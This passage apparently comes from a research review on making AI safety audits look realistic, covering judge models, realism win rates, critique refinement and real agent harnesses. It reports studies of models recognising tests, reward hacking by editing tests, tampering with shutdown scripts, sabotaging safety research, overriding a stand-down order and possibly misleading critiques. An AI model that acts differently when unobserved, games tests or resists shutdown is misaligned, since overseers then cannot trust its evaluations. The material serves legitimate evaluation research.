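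Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rewrote each scenario using the reasons behind its rating, and rated the new version. This made no difference, even after three to five rounds. The experimenters next lengthened the prompts from 2,000–3,000 tokens to 8,000–12,000, changed the user's goal partway through, softened the dilemmas, and added jargon and typing errors. Together, these changes lowered the ratings only to 0.80–0.90. Further rewriting lowered them to about 0.75–0.80, but by then the scenarios no longer worked as tests.

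The model's stated reasons for its ratings help explain why editing had so little effect. They included a contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions in 97 percent of cases, threats against the AI in 89 percent, and references to monitoring in 83 percent. Adding typing errors can't hide the contradiction, which the test needs. According to a later note from the post's author, the ratings did shift towards real use when the rewriting no longer had to preserve the conflict.

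The modest fall may still have been meaningful. A commenter who had run similar experiments reported that recent Claude models tended to give unrealistic environments scores of 0.7 to 0.9 and realistic ones 0.1 to 0.3, with few scores in between, though this impression came from only a couple of environments. Kissane and colleagues saw a similar split in Sonnet 4.5's scores. A scenario could therefore become much more realistic before its score changed much.

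Models have improved at this task since 2025. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89 across Anthropic's models, from 0.78 to 0.83 across OpenAI's and from 0.76 to 0.87 across Google's, and each company's newest model scored highest. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025, because both the transcripts and the questions had changed.

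The mix of transcripts also makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Chats made up 76 percent of the evaluation transcripts and 56 percent of the real ones, so a judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would get an AUROC of about 0.60 from that rule alone. Many of the evaluations were short question-and-answer items, so the results are better evidence of how well judges recognise benchmarks than of how well they recognise scenarios written to resemble ordinary work.

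### When most flags are false alarms

A detector that flags 99 percent of synthetic transcripts can still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags if synthetic transcripts are rare. Suppose, however, that half of a team's 10,000 transcripts are synthetic, and that its detector has that hit rate and the 5.38 percent false-alarm rate that Williams and colleagues measured. It would flag 4,950 synthetic transcripts and about 269 real ones, so about 95 percent of the flagged transcripts would be synthetic.

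If only 1 percent of 10,000 transcripts were synthetic, the detector would flag 99 of the 100 synthetic transcripts, but also about 533 of the 9,900 real ones. The probability that a flagged transcript is synthetic would fall to about 16 percent, even though the detector's error rates are unchanged.

The calculation is easier in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

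Here the ratio is 0.99/0.0538, or about 18. A flag raises even odds that a transcript is synthetic to about 18 to 1, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 5. If less than 5.2 percent of the transcripts are synthetic, a flagged transcript is more likely to be real. The false-alarm rate also varies with the material, and it would probably be higher for real requests involving harm, because some judges mistake them for tests.

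The same arithmetic applies to a target that changes its behaviour whenever it suspects a test. If 1 percent of its conversations were tests and it recognised them as well as this detector does, about 84 percent of the conversations it suspected of being tests would be with real users. A target disposed to misbehave only in real use would therefore miss some chances to do so, but it would still behave as if unobserved in almost 95 percent of real conversations.

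### What the question asks and what the score means

Judges can give opposite answers about the same transcript when the question changes. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 classified between 0 and 5 percent of transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89 percent of the same transcripts when asked about its origin. The benchmarks were a small version of SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, and GDPval, which uses work tasks with economic value. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain a task that somebody needed done. Kissane and colleagues ask about the transcript's objective, so a judge might answer their question differently from one about the transcript's origin.

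In the routine disk-space case, a judge might well rate the session as genuine because the developer seems to want to free up space. The same judge might change its answer if asked whether somebody generated the session for a test suite, because the old directory happens to be the only backup.

The best questions also differ from model to model. Needham and colleagues chose five questions by their performance and cost on GPT-4.1, then used them for every model. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions and, for each judge, tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts. With that many combinations, some would score well by luck, but on held-out transcripts the selected questions still gave an AUROC of 0.91 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.90 for Opus 4.6. Needham and colleagues' fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, but did about as well as the selected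 questions for GPT-5.4.

Li and colleagues scored each transcript by the share of questions answered "evaluation". With five questions, scores can only run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A score of 0.8 means that four of the five answers were "evaluation". It can be read as an 80 percent probability only if the judge is calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the transcripts it scores at 0.8 are tests.

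Calibration also depends on the mix of transcripts. With the detector from the example, the right probability for a flagged transcript is 0.95 in one pile and 0.16 in the other. Most prompts don't mention the mix, so the judge has to guess it. One commenter on the rewritten Apollo tests suggested that the question pushes this guess towards even odds, because users almost never ask a model whether they are testing it. A member of a team that had run a similar study also commented that models sometimes cited the question as evidence of a test.

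Reporting AUROC removes part of this problem. If the question adds 0.2 to every score, the ranking of tests and real sessions stays the same. But if it raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous real sessions, the ranking changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this effect, because they had no way to get a rating without asking the question. Researchers can at least ask the judge the same question about real sessions of the same kind, so that they can compare a synthetic case's score of 4 out of 10 with the scores of real sessions.

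Those real sessions should come from the same family of models as the target. Li and colleagues had six models rate real coding sessions that the same six had produced with users. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 had an average evaluation score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models, even though every session was real. The model that produced the session accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores. Judges gave similar average scores to sessions from their own family (0.498) and from other families (0.521).

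This result complicates comparisons between synthetic and real transcripts. If a team ran its disk-space scenario on Claude and compared the transcripts with real Gemini sessions, the judges could rate the synthetic ones as more realistic simply because Claude's replies look more like real use to them. Writing new replies for the end of each real session doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, the original model still accounted for 8.4 to 11.3 percent of the variation.

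### Checking realism as the auditor writes

A judge can also check a transcript while it is being generated. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic added a realism classifier, a prompted model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it. If an action looks too implausible, the classifier blocks it and the auditor has to write a new version. In the disk-space case, the classifier should reject a tool called `free_disk_space` or a directory listing that contradicts an earlier one.

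Anthropic tried to make the classifier block unrealistic details of the environment but accept whatever the seed instruction needed, so that it would not remove the hazard. The boundary between the two is often unclear, and the classifier sometimes blocks too much or too little.

Anthropic tested the classifier together with a manual revision of the seed instructions, which added specific names and places and made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. The experiment covered 10 targets and used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged every transcript independently. Evaluation awareness fell for most targets. For Claude models, the median relative reductions were:

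| Change | Reduction in evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Revised seed instructions only | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If a model had mentioned being tested in 20 percent of runs, a 47.3 percent reduction would lower that to about 10.5 percent. Two independent changes of these sizes would together cut the rate by about 51 percent, so the classifier and the revised seeds seem to have removed mostly different cues.

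Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several took fewer drastic, unrequested actions. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the opportunities now came later, among routine material, and some targets missed or ignored them. A more realistic scenario can therefore make a target look safer because it never noticed the hazard. For example, an agent that never opens the log about the expired off-site copies may leave the backup directory alone without knowing that it holds the last backup.

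The reductions also cover only the awareness that targets put into words. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. Later results from Ahlqvist and colleagues give reason to doubt that expectation. In their coding audits, the classifier did not raise GPT-5.5's realism win rate above 1 percent, so GPT-5.5 could still pick out the audit almost every time.

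Ahlqvist and colleagues also used single-transcript ratings to choose between versions of each auditor message. A copy of the target read the conversation up to that point and had to answer "audit" or "deployment". They calculated the probability of each answer from the copy's token probabilities, kept the version with the highest probability of "deployment", and asked the copy for criticism to guide the next revision. After 11 rounds of revision per message, verbalized awareness in Opus 4.7 fell from 19 percent to under 1 percent. Verbalized awareness alone would have overstated the progress, since the model's realism win rate rose only from 3 to 11 percent, meaning it still recognised the audit in 89 percent of pairs.

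In *LURE*, Ivanov and Africa (2026) instead reduce the amount of invented material by replaying a realistic agent session and adding the test prompt at the end. They measure realism by searching for verbalized awareness and by having judge models estimate the probability that a log comes from an evaluation. Using both makes sense because a judge may recognise a test that the target never mentioned, and the target may voice suspicion about a log that the judge accepted.

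Ivanov and Africa built tests of scheming, sabotage of AI safety work and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They report that the tests were much harder to distinguish from deployment than widely used benchmarks or the output of synthetic scenario generators, and could come close to the realism of real conversations. However, a judge that rates a whole log may give too much weight to the long replayed part and miss an artificial final message, which the target has to answer. Rating the final message separately, with just enough of the session to understand it, would show whether that message is realistic too.

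## Language models that pick the real transcript from a pair

When a judge rates one transcript at a time, its score depends partly on how common it assumes tests are. Researchers can remove this dependence by showing the judge two transcripts and telling it that exactly one is synthetic. The judge then only has to pick the one that looks more like real use. Kissane and colleagues, building on work by Souly and colleagues, turned this comparison into a metric called the realism win rate.

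### From pairs to a rate

Suppose a team has run 10 audits of the routine disk-space case and has 25 real coding sessions for comparison. It pairs every audit with every session, which gives 250 pairs. For each pair, the judge ranks the two transcripts by realism, and the audit wins if it ranks higher. A judge may favour whichever transcript it reads first, so the team shows it each pair in both orders. With *A* audits and *N* real transcripts:

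realism win rate = (verdicts in which the judge takes the audit for the real transcript) / (2 × *A* × *N*)

If the model picks the audit transcript as the real one in 150 of the 500 verdicts, the rate is 30 percent. Showing each pair only once, in random order, requires half as many verdicts but corrects less exactly for any preference the model has for one position.

The judge is wrong whenever an audit wins, so its accuracy is 1 minus the win rate, or 70 percent here. If the judge gave every transcript a fixed realism score and always chose the transcript with the higher score, this accuracy would equal the AUROC of that score. Language models are not always this consistent, and Ahlqvist and colleagues found intransitive cases, in which transcript A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

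Kissane and colleagues prefer the win rate to single ratings partly because it changes more gradually. Their single ratings clustered around a few values, whereas an audit compared with 25 real transcripts can win anywhere from 0 to 25 pairs. A team revising its scenarios can therefore see small improvements.

They also tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts and asking the judge to find it. Agent sessions are so long that the combined transcripts often exceeded the amount of text the judge could read. The judge could also pick the odd one out without recognising it as a test. When the real transcripts came from WildChat, for example, it noted that the audit was much longer than the others, although many tests are short. A pair gives the judge less opportunity to pick a transcript this way.

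### How many audits a rate rests on

A win rate based on 250 pairs is less precise than the number of pairs suggests if they come from only ten audits, each used in 25 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a rate of 30 percent would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. But all 25 pairs that contain the same audit share its flaws. If the auditor gave the target a tool called `free_disk_space`, the judge can use that name as a clue every time. In the extreme case, three audits win all their pairs and the other seven lose all of theirs. The rate is still 30 percent, but the sample is effectively three successes in ten attempts, so the standard error is about 15 points.

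The simplest remedy is to calculate one win rate per audit and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the ten win rates. Adding real transcripts makes each win rate more precise, but it doesn't compensate for having only ten audits.

Audits can also depend on each other. Lim and Neo compared 90 audits with 30 real sessions, which makes 2,700 pairs, but the auditor had built the 90 audits from only 10 real coding sessions, nine from each. Differences between those 10 sessions accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the audits' win rates, so the 90 audits carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Lim and Neo therefore based their confidence intervals on the 10 sessions.

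The real transcripts cause a similar problem, because every audit is compared with the same 25. If five of them look so odd that the judge always mistakes them for tests, no audit can score below 20 percent, and running more audits would not change that.

### Weak judges and mistaken ones

A judge that notices little pushes the win rate towards 50 percent. Suppose it recognises the audit in a share *d* of pairs and guesses in the rest:

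realism win rate = (1 − *d*) / 2

A judge that recognises the audit in 90 percent of pairs gives a win rate of 5 percent, one that recognises it in 40 percent gives 30 percent, and one that never recognises it gives 50 percent. A team could therefore raise its rate from 5 to 30 percent by improving its audits or by switching to a less capable judge. A judge that always chose the first transcript would also give exactly 50 percent when each pair is shown in both orders.

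Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 judge the same audits, and the two judges differed greatly in how well they detected them. Their performance changed little with which of the two models had been the target. This is some evidence that the judges were not simply favouring transcripts in which their own model had written the replies, though it comes from only 10 audits per target.

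Results from Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that the choice of judge can have a large effect. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 was the auditor throughout, and each target also judged its own audits. Haiku 4.5 picked the audit as the real transcript in 66 percent of pairs, Sonnet 4.6 in 12 percent and Opus 4.7 in 3 percent. The transcripts differed somewhat because the targets replied differently, but nearly all came from the same seed instructions. A team that relied on Haiku's judgments would have thought its audits convincing.

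Haiku's 66 percent also shows why a higher rate is not always better. A judge that could not tell audits from real sessions would score 50 percent. Haiku could tell them apart to some extent but drew the wrong conclusion, so reversing its answers would give a detector that is right two times in three. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made the audits more convincing, Haiku's rate rose to 83 percent, further from 50. This helps if the aim is to keep Haiku from suspecting a test, but it does not mean the audits had become more like real sessions.

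### Real prompts, tools and code for the auditor

Kissane and colleagues used the measure to test whether an auditor writes better scenarios when it has real material to copy. They tested reward hacking, in which a model meets the success criterion without doing the work. The auditor sets up a project with a genuine bug and a failing test that includes a condition no code can meet. It then asks the target to fix the code and leave the tests alone. The target can tell the user about the impossible condition or quietly change the test.

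Five seed instructions placed this trap in different kinds of software, such as a plotting library and a database tool, and each produced 10 audits. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, with extended reasoning on only for the judge. The real transcripts were 25 sessions from the first author's use of Claude Code.

Audits that Petri built from scratch won 4.6 percent of pairs. The win rate rose to 32.8 percent when the team gave the auditor an indexed folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A folder with only system prompts and tool definitions still raised the rate substantially.

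The rise of 28.2 points is too large to be explained by chance variation in the pair counts. With 50 independent audits per condition, it would be almost four standard errors even if every audit had won all its pairs or none. This calculation ignores similarities between audits from the same seed, and it does not show how another person's sessions would have compared.

To help show what improved, Kissane and colleagues had a second judge sort the first judge's reasons for its correct verdicts on one seed instruction. With real material, the first judge cited "too clean" transcripts much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. In the disk-space case, a real server's directory names would make the listing convincingly untidy,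 but the auditor would have more sizes to add up correctly.

The material in the folder suited these scenarios unusually well, and included a real bug from the plotting library Matplotlib. When the team substituted less relevant codebases, the win rate fell only slightly, although the auditor was more likely to ignore them and invent its own. But in chat tests of sycophancy, giving the auditor examples of real users' messages made its own opening messages hardly more convincing.

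Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic. But with 50 audits per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. If about half of the audits led to hacking, the rate would have had to change by about 28 percentage points for a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is known for reward hacking, hacked slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were again wide. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test. At a win rate of 32.8 percent, the judge still identified the audit in two thirds of pairs.

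The choice of real transcripts affects these figures too. One researcher's everyday coding sessions have lower stakes than most audits, so a judge could do well by assuming that the more dangerous transcript is the test. Kissane and colleagues therefore collected a second set of 10 coding sessions and 20 WildChat conversations, half of which involved misuse or harmful requests and half of which involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The second set makes danger a less reliable clue, but it also pairs coding audits with chats that have no tools or files.

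### Revising each message with the target's help

Real material improves an audit once, but Ahlqvist and colleagues designed critique refinement to keep improving audits as they spent more computing time. As in their version with single ratings, a copy of the target criticises the auditor's draft and the auditor rewrites it, but here another copy compares the old and new drafts side by side and chooses the more convincing one. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of each action, put each through two rounds of criticism, then compared the four results in a knockout and sent the winner.

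The experiment covered 149 of Petri's seed instructions. The real transcripts were 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions from people working on AI safety. The target again acted as judge. The win rate rose from 10 to 26 percent for Sonnet 4.6, from 2 to 7 percent for Opus 4.8, from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 14 to 23 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Revising a draft in response to criticism helped more than choosing among several drafts. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 successive revisions raised the win rate from 9 to 34 percent, while extra drafts without revision barely helped. Ahlqvist and colleagues think this is because corrections build on one another, whereas new drafts are only further samples of what the auditor would write anyway.

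They also checked whether the money would have been better spent on more audit attempts. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, let it try several branches, and selected the most realistic one. For Sonnet 4.6, that branch won 25.8 percent of comparisons, close to the 27.8 percent for critique refinement on the same real transcripts. But they had used the same comparisons to choose the branch and to score it, which favours lucky branches. When they chose the branch on half of the comparisons and scored it on the other half, its win rate fell to 17.6 percent. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6 to 1.6 percent, no better than an ordinary audit.

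More realistic messages often follow the seed instruction less closely. In the disk-space case, a critic might point out that most companies have working off-site copies. If the auditor added such copies, the session would look more ordinary but would no longer contain the hazard. A judge scored each audit from 0 to 1 on how well it carried out its instruction. The score for Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.89 to 0.79 after 16 revisions. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 after only the two rounds used in the main setting.

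GPT-5.5's criticism caused its steeper fall in instruction-following. About 9 percent of its critiques mentioned the specific goal of the audit, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. When Opus replaced it as critic and GPT-5.5 remained the target, the audits followed their instructions again. Realism still improved among seeds whose instruction-following scores stayed close to the original level, so the gains do not depend on abandoning the instruction.

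### Changed audits and changed misbehaviour

The revised audits also elicited different behaviour from the models. The judge's overall score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues read many of the transcripts and found that the audits had become longer, slower to reach the harmful part and less blunt.

In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The original system prompt described the business openly, the user asked for MDMA, and every target refused. The revised system prompt read like ordinary online-shop software, and the user asked for vendors with good reviews after a bad experience with a scammer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the catalogue and returned a ranked table of sellers, then acknowledged its mistake a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

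Another scenario puts the target in charge of monitoring emissions at a power station. In the original, GPT-5.5 overrode an order to stand down and sent a second alert after learning that a falsified report would go to the regulator within the hour. In the revised version, no falsified report was on its way and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 sent one alert through the approved channel and left the remaining decision to management.

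The revision in the second example changed the scenario's realism and also removed the emergency that had provoked the drastic action. A difference in misbehaviour therefore cannot be attributed to evaluation awareness alone, and the example does not show that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it doesn't suspect a test.

### When the target judges its own audits

Critique refinement uses copies of the target to criticise drafts, choose between them and produce the final win rate, so the score is close to what the method optimises. The auditor may learn to remove only the flaws that one model notices. The tasks differ slightly, because the copies choose between two drafts during the audit, while the final judge compares a finished audit with a real transcript. But the rise in win rate from 10 to 26 percent for Sonnet 4.6 is still mainly evidence about what Sonnet 4.6 can detect.

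Some evidence suggests that the improvement extends beyond the original judge. The team member who labelled the 65 transcripts for evaluation awareness almost never knew which method had produced them. The revised audit was rated lower for evaluation awareness in 31 of 52 matched comparisons and higher in only 4. In initial experiments, the win rate also rose when other models acted as judge. These results are stronger evidence that there was an improvement than of how large it was.

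Using the target as critic makes sense if the purpose is to keep that target from recognising a test, but it also gives the target some influence over the test. The target could deliberately give poor advice or leave a familiar clue in place so that it can recognise future audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning but did not investigate further.

### Running the target in a real harness

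For coding audits, the same team developed a second technique, DISH, which runs the target model inside a working agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They used Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI for Gemini. The harness supplies its own system prompt, tool definitions and reminders. DISH intercepts the messages between the harness and the model, so the auditor can still write the user's requests and the tools' results.

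Ahlqvist and colleagues tested it on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each.

| Target and judge | Default Petri | Real harness |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target, including 9 percent for GPT-5.5. The two techniques therefore seem to remove different flaws. The harness alone did not make targets mention tests less often. For Opus 4.7, adding critique refinement lowered the average awareness score from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

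With a real harness, the target would have the same shell as in ordinary use, so no tool called `free_disk_space` would reveal that the disk-space case is synthetic. But the auditor would still invent the directory listing that the shell returns.

### Simulated tool results against real ones

Williams and colleagues worked on simulated tool results by applying deployment simulation to coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.5 wrote a new ending to each session, while GPT-5.4 simulated the results of its tool calls. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, was given the shared beginning followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one.

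The simulated endings won 11.6 percent of comparisons at first. The team then gave the simulator four kinds of help. It could read the original session and reuse the result of any identical tool call. It could actually run many commands in a container with a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could search past tool calls and their results, and it could read from network services but not change them. Each seemed to help on its own, and together they raised the win rate to 49.5 percent.

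In the disk-space case, a container could measure the actual directory sizes, so the listing would add up. But this works only for files that the team has saved. A copy of the developer's code would not include the contents of `db-02`, so the simulator would have to rely on the original session or on similar results from other sessions.

A rate of 49.5 percent is almost exactly what guessing would give, but the tuning behind it calls for some caution. Over eight rounds, automated agents alternately improved the simulator's prompt to fool the discriminator more often and the discriminator's prompt to catch the simulator more often. Strengthening the discriminator made the test harder to pass, but the simulator had adapted to that particular discriminator, and both used the same underlying model. A different model that had taken no part in the tuning would provide a stronger test.

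GPT-5.4 had written the real ending in every pair and GPT-5.5 the simulated one, but the discriminator also seems to have made little or no use of this clue. Suh and Chang found that differences between the models that wrote the replies were by far the largest shortcut for their classifiers, so a trained classifier might well separate endings that this discriminator could not.

### Audits that continue a real session

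The continuation audits by Lim and Neo also start from real coding sessions, but the auditor steers them towards situations where the target might overstep its instructions. A language model picks a natural place for the auditor to take over, and the auditor then has at most three exchanges with the target. In one scenario, the target tries to publish its code but its password is rejected, and a colleague's working password is in a nearby file.

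To interpret the win rate of these continuations, Lim and Neo first had to know what a genuine session would score. Two sets of sessions drawn at random from the same pool should win about half the time against each other, whatever the judge's quirks. But the sessions they continued had passed filters that did not apply to the 30 real sessions in the reference set, and there were only 10 of them. So they gave the original sessions to the judge in the same way as the audits:

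| Transcript | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original real sessions | 0.43 |
| Continuations of those sessions | 0.42 |
| Audits built from scratch with Petri | 0.29 |

Scoring real sessions calibrates the judge. The audits from scratch seem to fall 21 points short of the theoretical 0.50, but they fall 14 points short of real sessions scored under the same conditions. If the reference set contained many strange sessions, the rates for both real sessions and audits would tend to rise, and the gap between them would still be informative.

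The continuations scored 1.2 points below their originals, with a 95 percent interval from 4.0 points below to 1.5 points above. However, the judge read each continuation together with the real session that came before it. The sessions Lim and Neo drew on had a median length of 8 turns, so much of what the judge read could be real. If the judge based its choice on the real part in four fifths of comparisons, and the continuation was 20 points less convincing in the rest, the overall rate would fall by only 4 points, just within the interval.

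Lim and Neo also cut each audit and its original to the same length, which gave rates of 0.44 and 0.45. This rules out length as the reason for the small gap, but not the effect of the shared beginning. When the audit was longer, the cut would also have removed some of the invented part. A harder test would show the judge only the last few exchanges, with just enough context to understand them. Williams and colleagues' design, which compares two endings to the same session, would be harder still, although a planted password might reveal which ending is the audit.

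The auditor and the judge were both DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the judge might have overlooked habits it shares with the auditor. That cannot fully explain the result, because the same model also wrote the audits from scratch, and the judge often caught those. The targets rarely voiced suspicion either. A search of the 900 continuations in the full study found none in which the target said outright that it was being tested, and five in which it wondered. The same search flagged one of 100 real sessions.

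Some of what made the runs realistic also weakened the test. Lim and Neo told the auditor to observe and not to push, so in several runs the target never came across the colleague's password.

### Why rates from different papers do not compare

The four teams all report the share of pairs that a synthetic transcript wins, but their results aren't directly comparable because each rate also depends on the judge, the real transcripts and the scenarios.

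| Study | Judge | Real transcripts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, reward hacking | Sonnet 4.5 | 25 coding sessions by one researcher | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, critique refinement on Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 20 chats and 20 coding sessions | 10% | 26% |
| Williams and colleagues, simulated tools | GPT-5.4 | Real ending of the same session | 11.6% | 49.5% |
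| Lim and Neo, continuation audits | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 coding sessions, 10 with misbehaviour | 29% | 42% |

Three of these studies measured audits that Petri had built from scratch and found rates of 4.6, 10 and 29 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash may be a worse judge at picking out the real transcript, so these rates don't show that it is a better auditor than Claude. Lim and Neo also used a gentler prompt and milder scenarios, and a third of their real sessions contained misbehaviour.

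Giving an auditor real prompts, tools and code can produce very different win rates. Kissane and colleagues' audits reached 32.8 percent with this kind of material. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' own coding scenarios, with GPT-5.5 as target and judge, the win rate did not exceed 1 percent.

Comparisons within one study can also mislead if the judge changes along with the target. After critique refinement, audits of Sonnet 4.6 won 26 percent of pairs and audits of Opus 4.8 won 7 percent. The Opus audits may have been just as realistic, and Opus may have been better at picking the real transcript. To find out, researchers would need to have one judge compare both sets of audits with the same real transcripts. Comparing papers would also require the same seed instructions and a rate for real sessions scored the same way.

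## Why harmful and high-stakes content is taken for a test

A judge can pick out nearly every audit in a set without finding anything wrong with how the auditor wrote it. Suppose a team pairs 100 audits of the routine disk-space case with 100 real coding sessions, only two of which put irreplaceable data at risk. A judge that always calls the more dangerous transcript the test is right in 98 percent of pairs and guesses in the rest, so the realism win rate is 1 percent. If the team then gives the company working off-site copies, without correcting any tool names or dialogue, the audits become as harmless as most real sessions. The same judge then guesses in 98 percent of pairs and mistakes a dangerous real session for the test in the other 2 percent, so the win rate rises to 51 percent.

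A realism score can therefore partly measure how mild a scenario is. To find out how much, researchers have to vary the danger and the quality of the simulation separately.

### Ordinary tasks, real and simulated

In a case study by Souly and colleagues, published in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. A language model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but people who read a sample of those runs found only false alarms. This result would mean little if the models had behaved well because they recognised the test, so the team also measured how easily the models could recognise it.

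The team started with its own institute's use of Claude Code and rebuilt the sessions from logged requests. A language model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor then ran those tasks again with an invented user and invented tool results. The same simulator also ran the sabotage scenarios, in which the target might, for example, produce training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. The design has four cells, one of them empty:

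| | Real setting | Simulated setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | AISI staff's coding sessions | The same tasks, run again by the auditor |
| Tasks with an opportunity for sabotage | No records | The sabotage scenarios |

The two sets in the top row contain the same mix of tasks, so a judge cannot tell them apart by looking for danger. If it still succeeds, it must be using something about the environment, such as an odd tool result or a user who writes too neatly.

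On these ordinary tasks, most of the models tested did worse than guessing when they had to pick the evaluation from a pair. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time. But every model could tell the sabotage scenarios from the real sessions. The models' explanations often mentioned that the sabotage scenarios were more sensitive and had higher stakes.

Post-hoc questioning, in which the target judges its own run, gave similar results. Models judged the real sessions and the simulated ordinary tasks to be evaluations at similar rates, and the sabotage scenarios far more often. The two methods differed more on whether the institute's simulator had improved on the original Petri. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage runs from both, it found the new simulator's version less test-like 74 percent of the time, but post-hoc questioning showed only a slight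 improvement. This is probably because both transcripts in the pair involved sabotage, so the judge had to look at other details, whereas a model judging a single dangerous run may call it a test however good the simulation is.

The empty cell limits what the comparison can prove. The sabotage scenarios are more dangerous than the ordinary tasks, but they also require the auditor to invent more, including an internal version of Claude Code at Anthropic and research on unreleased models. Mistakes in those inventions could cause some of the suspicion. The auditor could also make a task more provocative than its instructions required. In some runs it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of offering pedagogical advice, and targets sometimes refused to help. All the real sessions also came from Sonnet 4.5, while each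 judge's simulated sessions contained its own replies. That difference may account for part of Opus 4.5's 62 percent.

### A harder test of the environment

Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the idea with newer models and found more flaws in the environment. They collected 50 real Claude Code sessions from people working on AI safety and gave the auditor the first user message of each. The auditor then tried to re-create what followed. The target model compared each re-creation with the original in both orders, which gave 100 verdicts per target. Both transcripts stopped before the second user message, so each contained one request and the agent's work on it.

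Critique refinement, in which a copy of the target criticises the auditor's drafts, raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points across four targets. Running the target in a real agent harness raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them and did not help on Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20 percent, and combining them did not reliably improve on the better one. The tasks were mundane coding work, so danger cannot explain why the models still identified at least four in five re-creations.

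The result is less encouraging than AISI's 62 percent accuracy, which corresponds to a win rate of 38 percent. The judges were newer than AISI's, and the auditor had less information than AISI's auditor, which had a summary based on the whole session. Opus 4.5's difficulty with ordinary tasks in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence about what current models can detect.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared each re-creation with all 50 real sessions, whatever their tasks:

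| Target and judge | Default Petri | Critique refinement | Real harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 51.4% | 44.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 27.1% | 29.0% |

For Sonnet 4.6, default Petri won 31.3 percent of these comparisons. It must have won less than 9 percent against the original session for the same task, because a gain of at least 11 points still left it under 20. Changing only the real transcript in each pair therefore changed the win rate more than threefold. The judge may choose by subject when the tasks differ, and sometimes choose wrongly, whereas it can compare the two environments directly when the tasks match.

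### Shutdown alerts and real harmful chats

Kissane and colleagues found that realistic material did little to make a scenario seem real when its story was implausible. In their shutdown audits, Claude Sonnet 4 was told that a newer model was about to replace it, and had a chance to tamper with the script that would shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 compared the transcripts with the researchers' mixed set of real coding sessions, harmful chats and chats with vulnerable users.

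In the original version, the target had administrator access, worked through a queue of small editing tasks, and was under orders to allow shutdowns. The seed instruction described the tasks as an "evaluation suite". The win rate stayed near 0 percent even when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. The researchers then rewrote the seed so that the target was building a tool for machine-learning research and had finished several steps before the alert appeared at the end of an ordinary tool result. This version won 15.0 percent of comparisons, or 19.3 percent when the auditor also had the real material.

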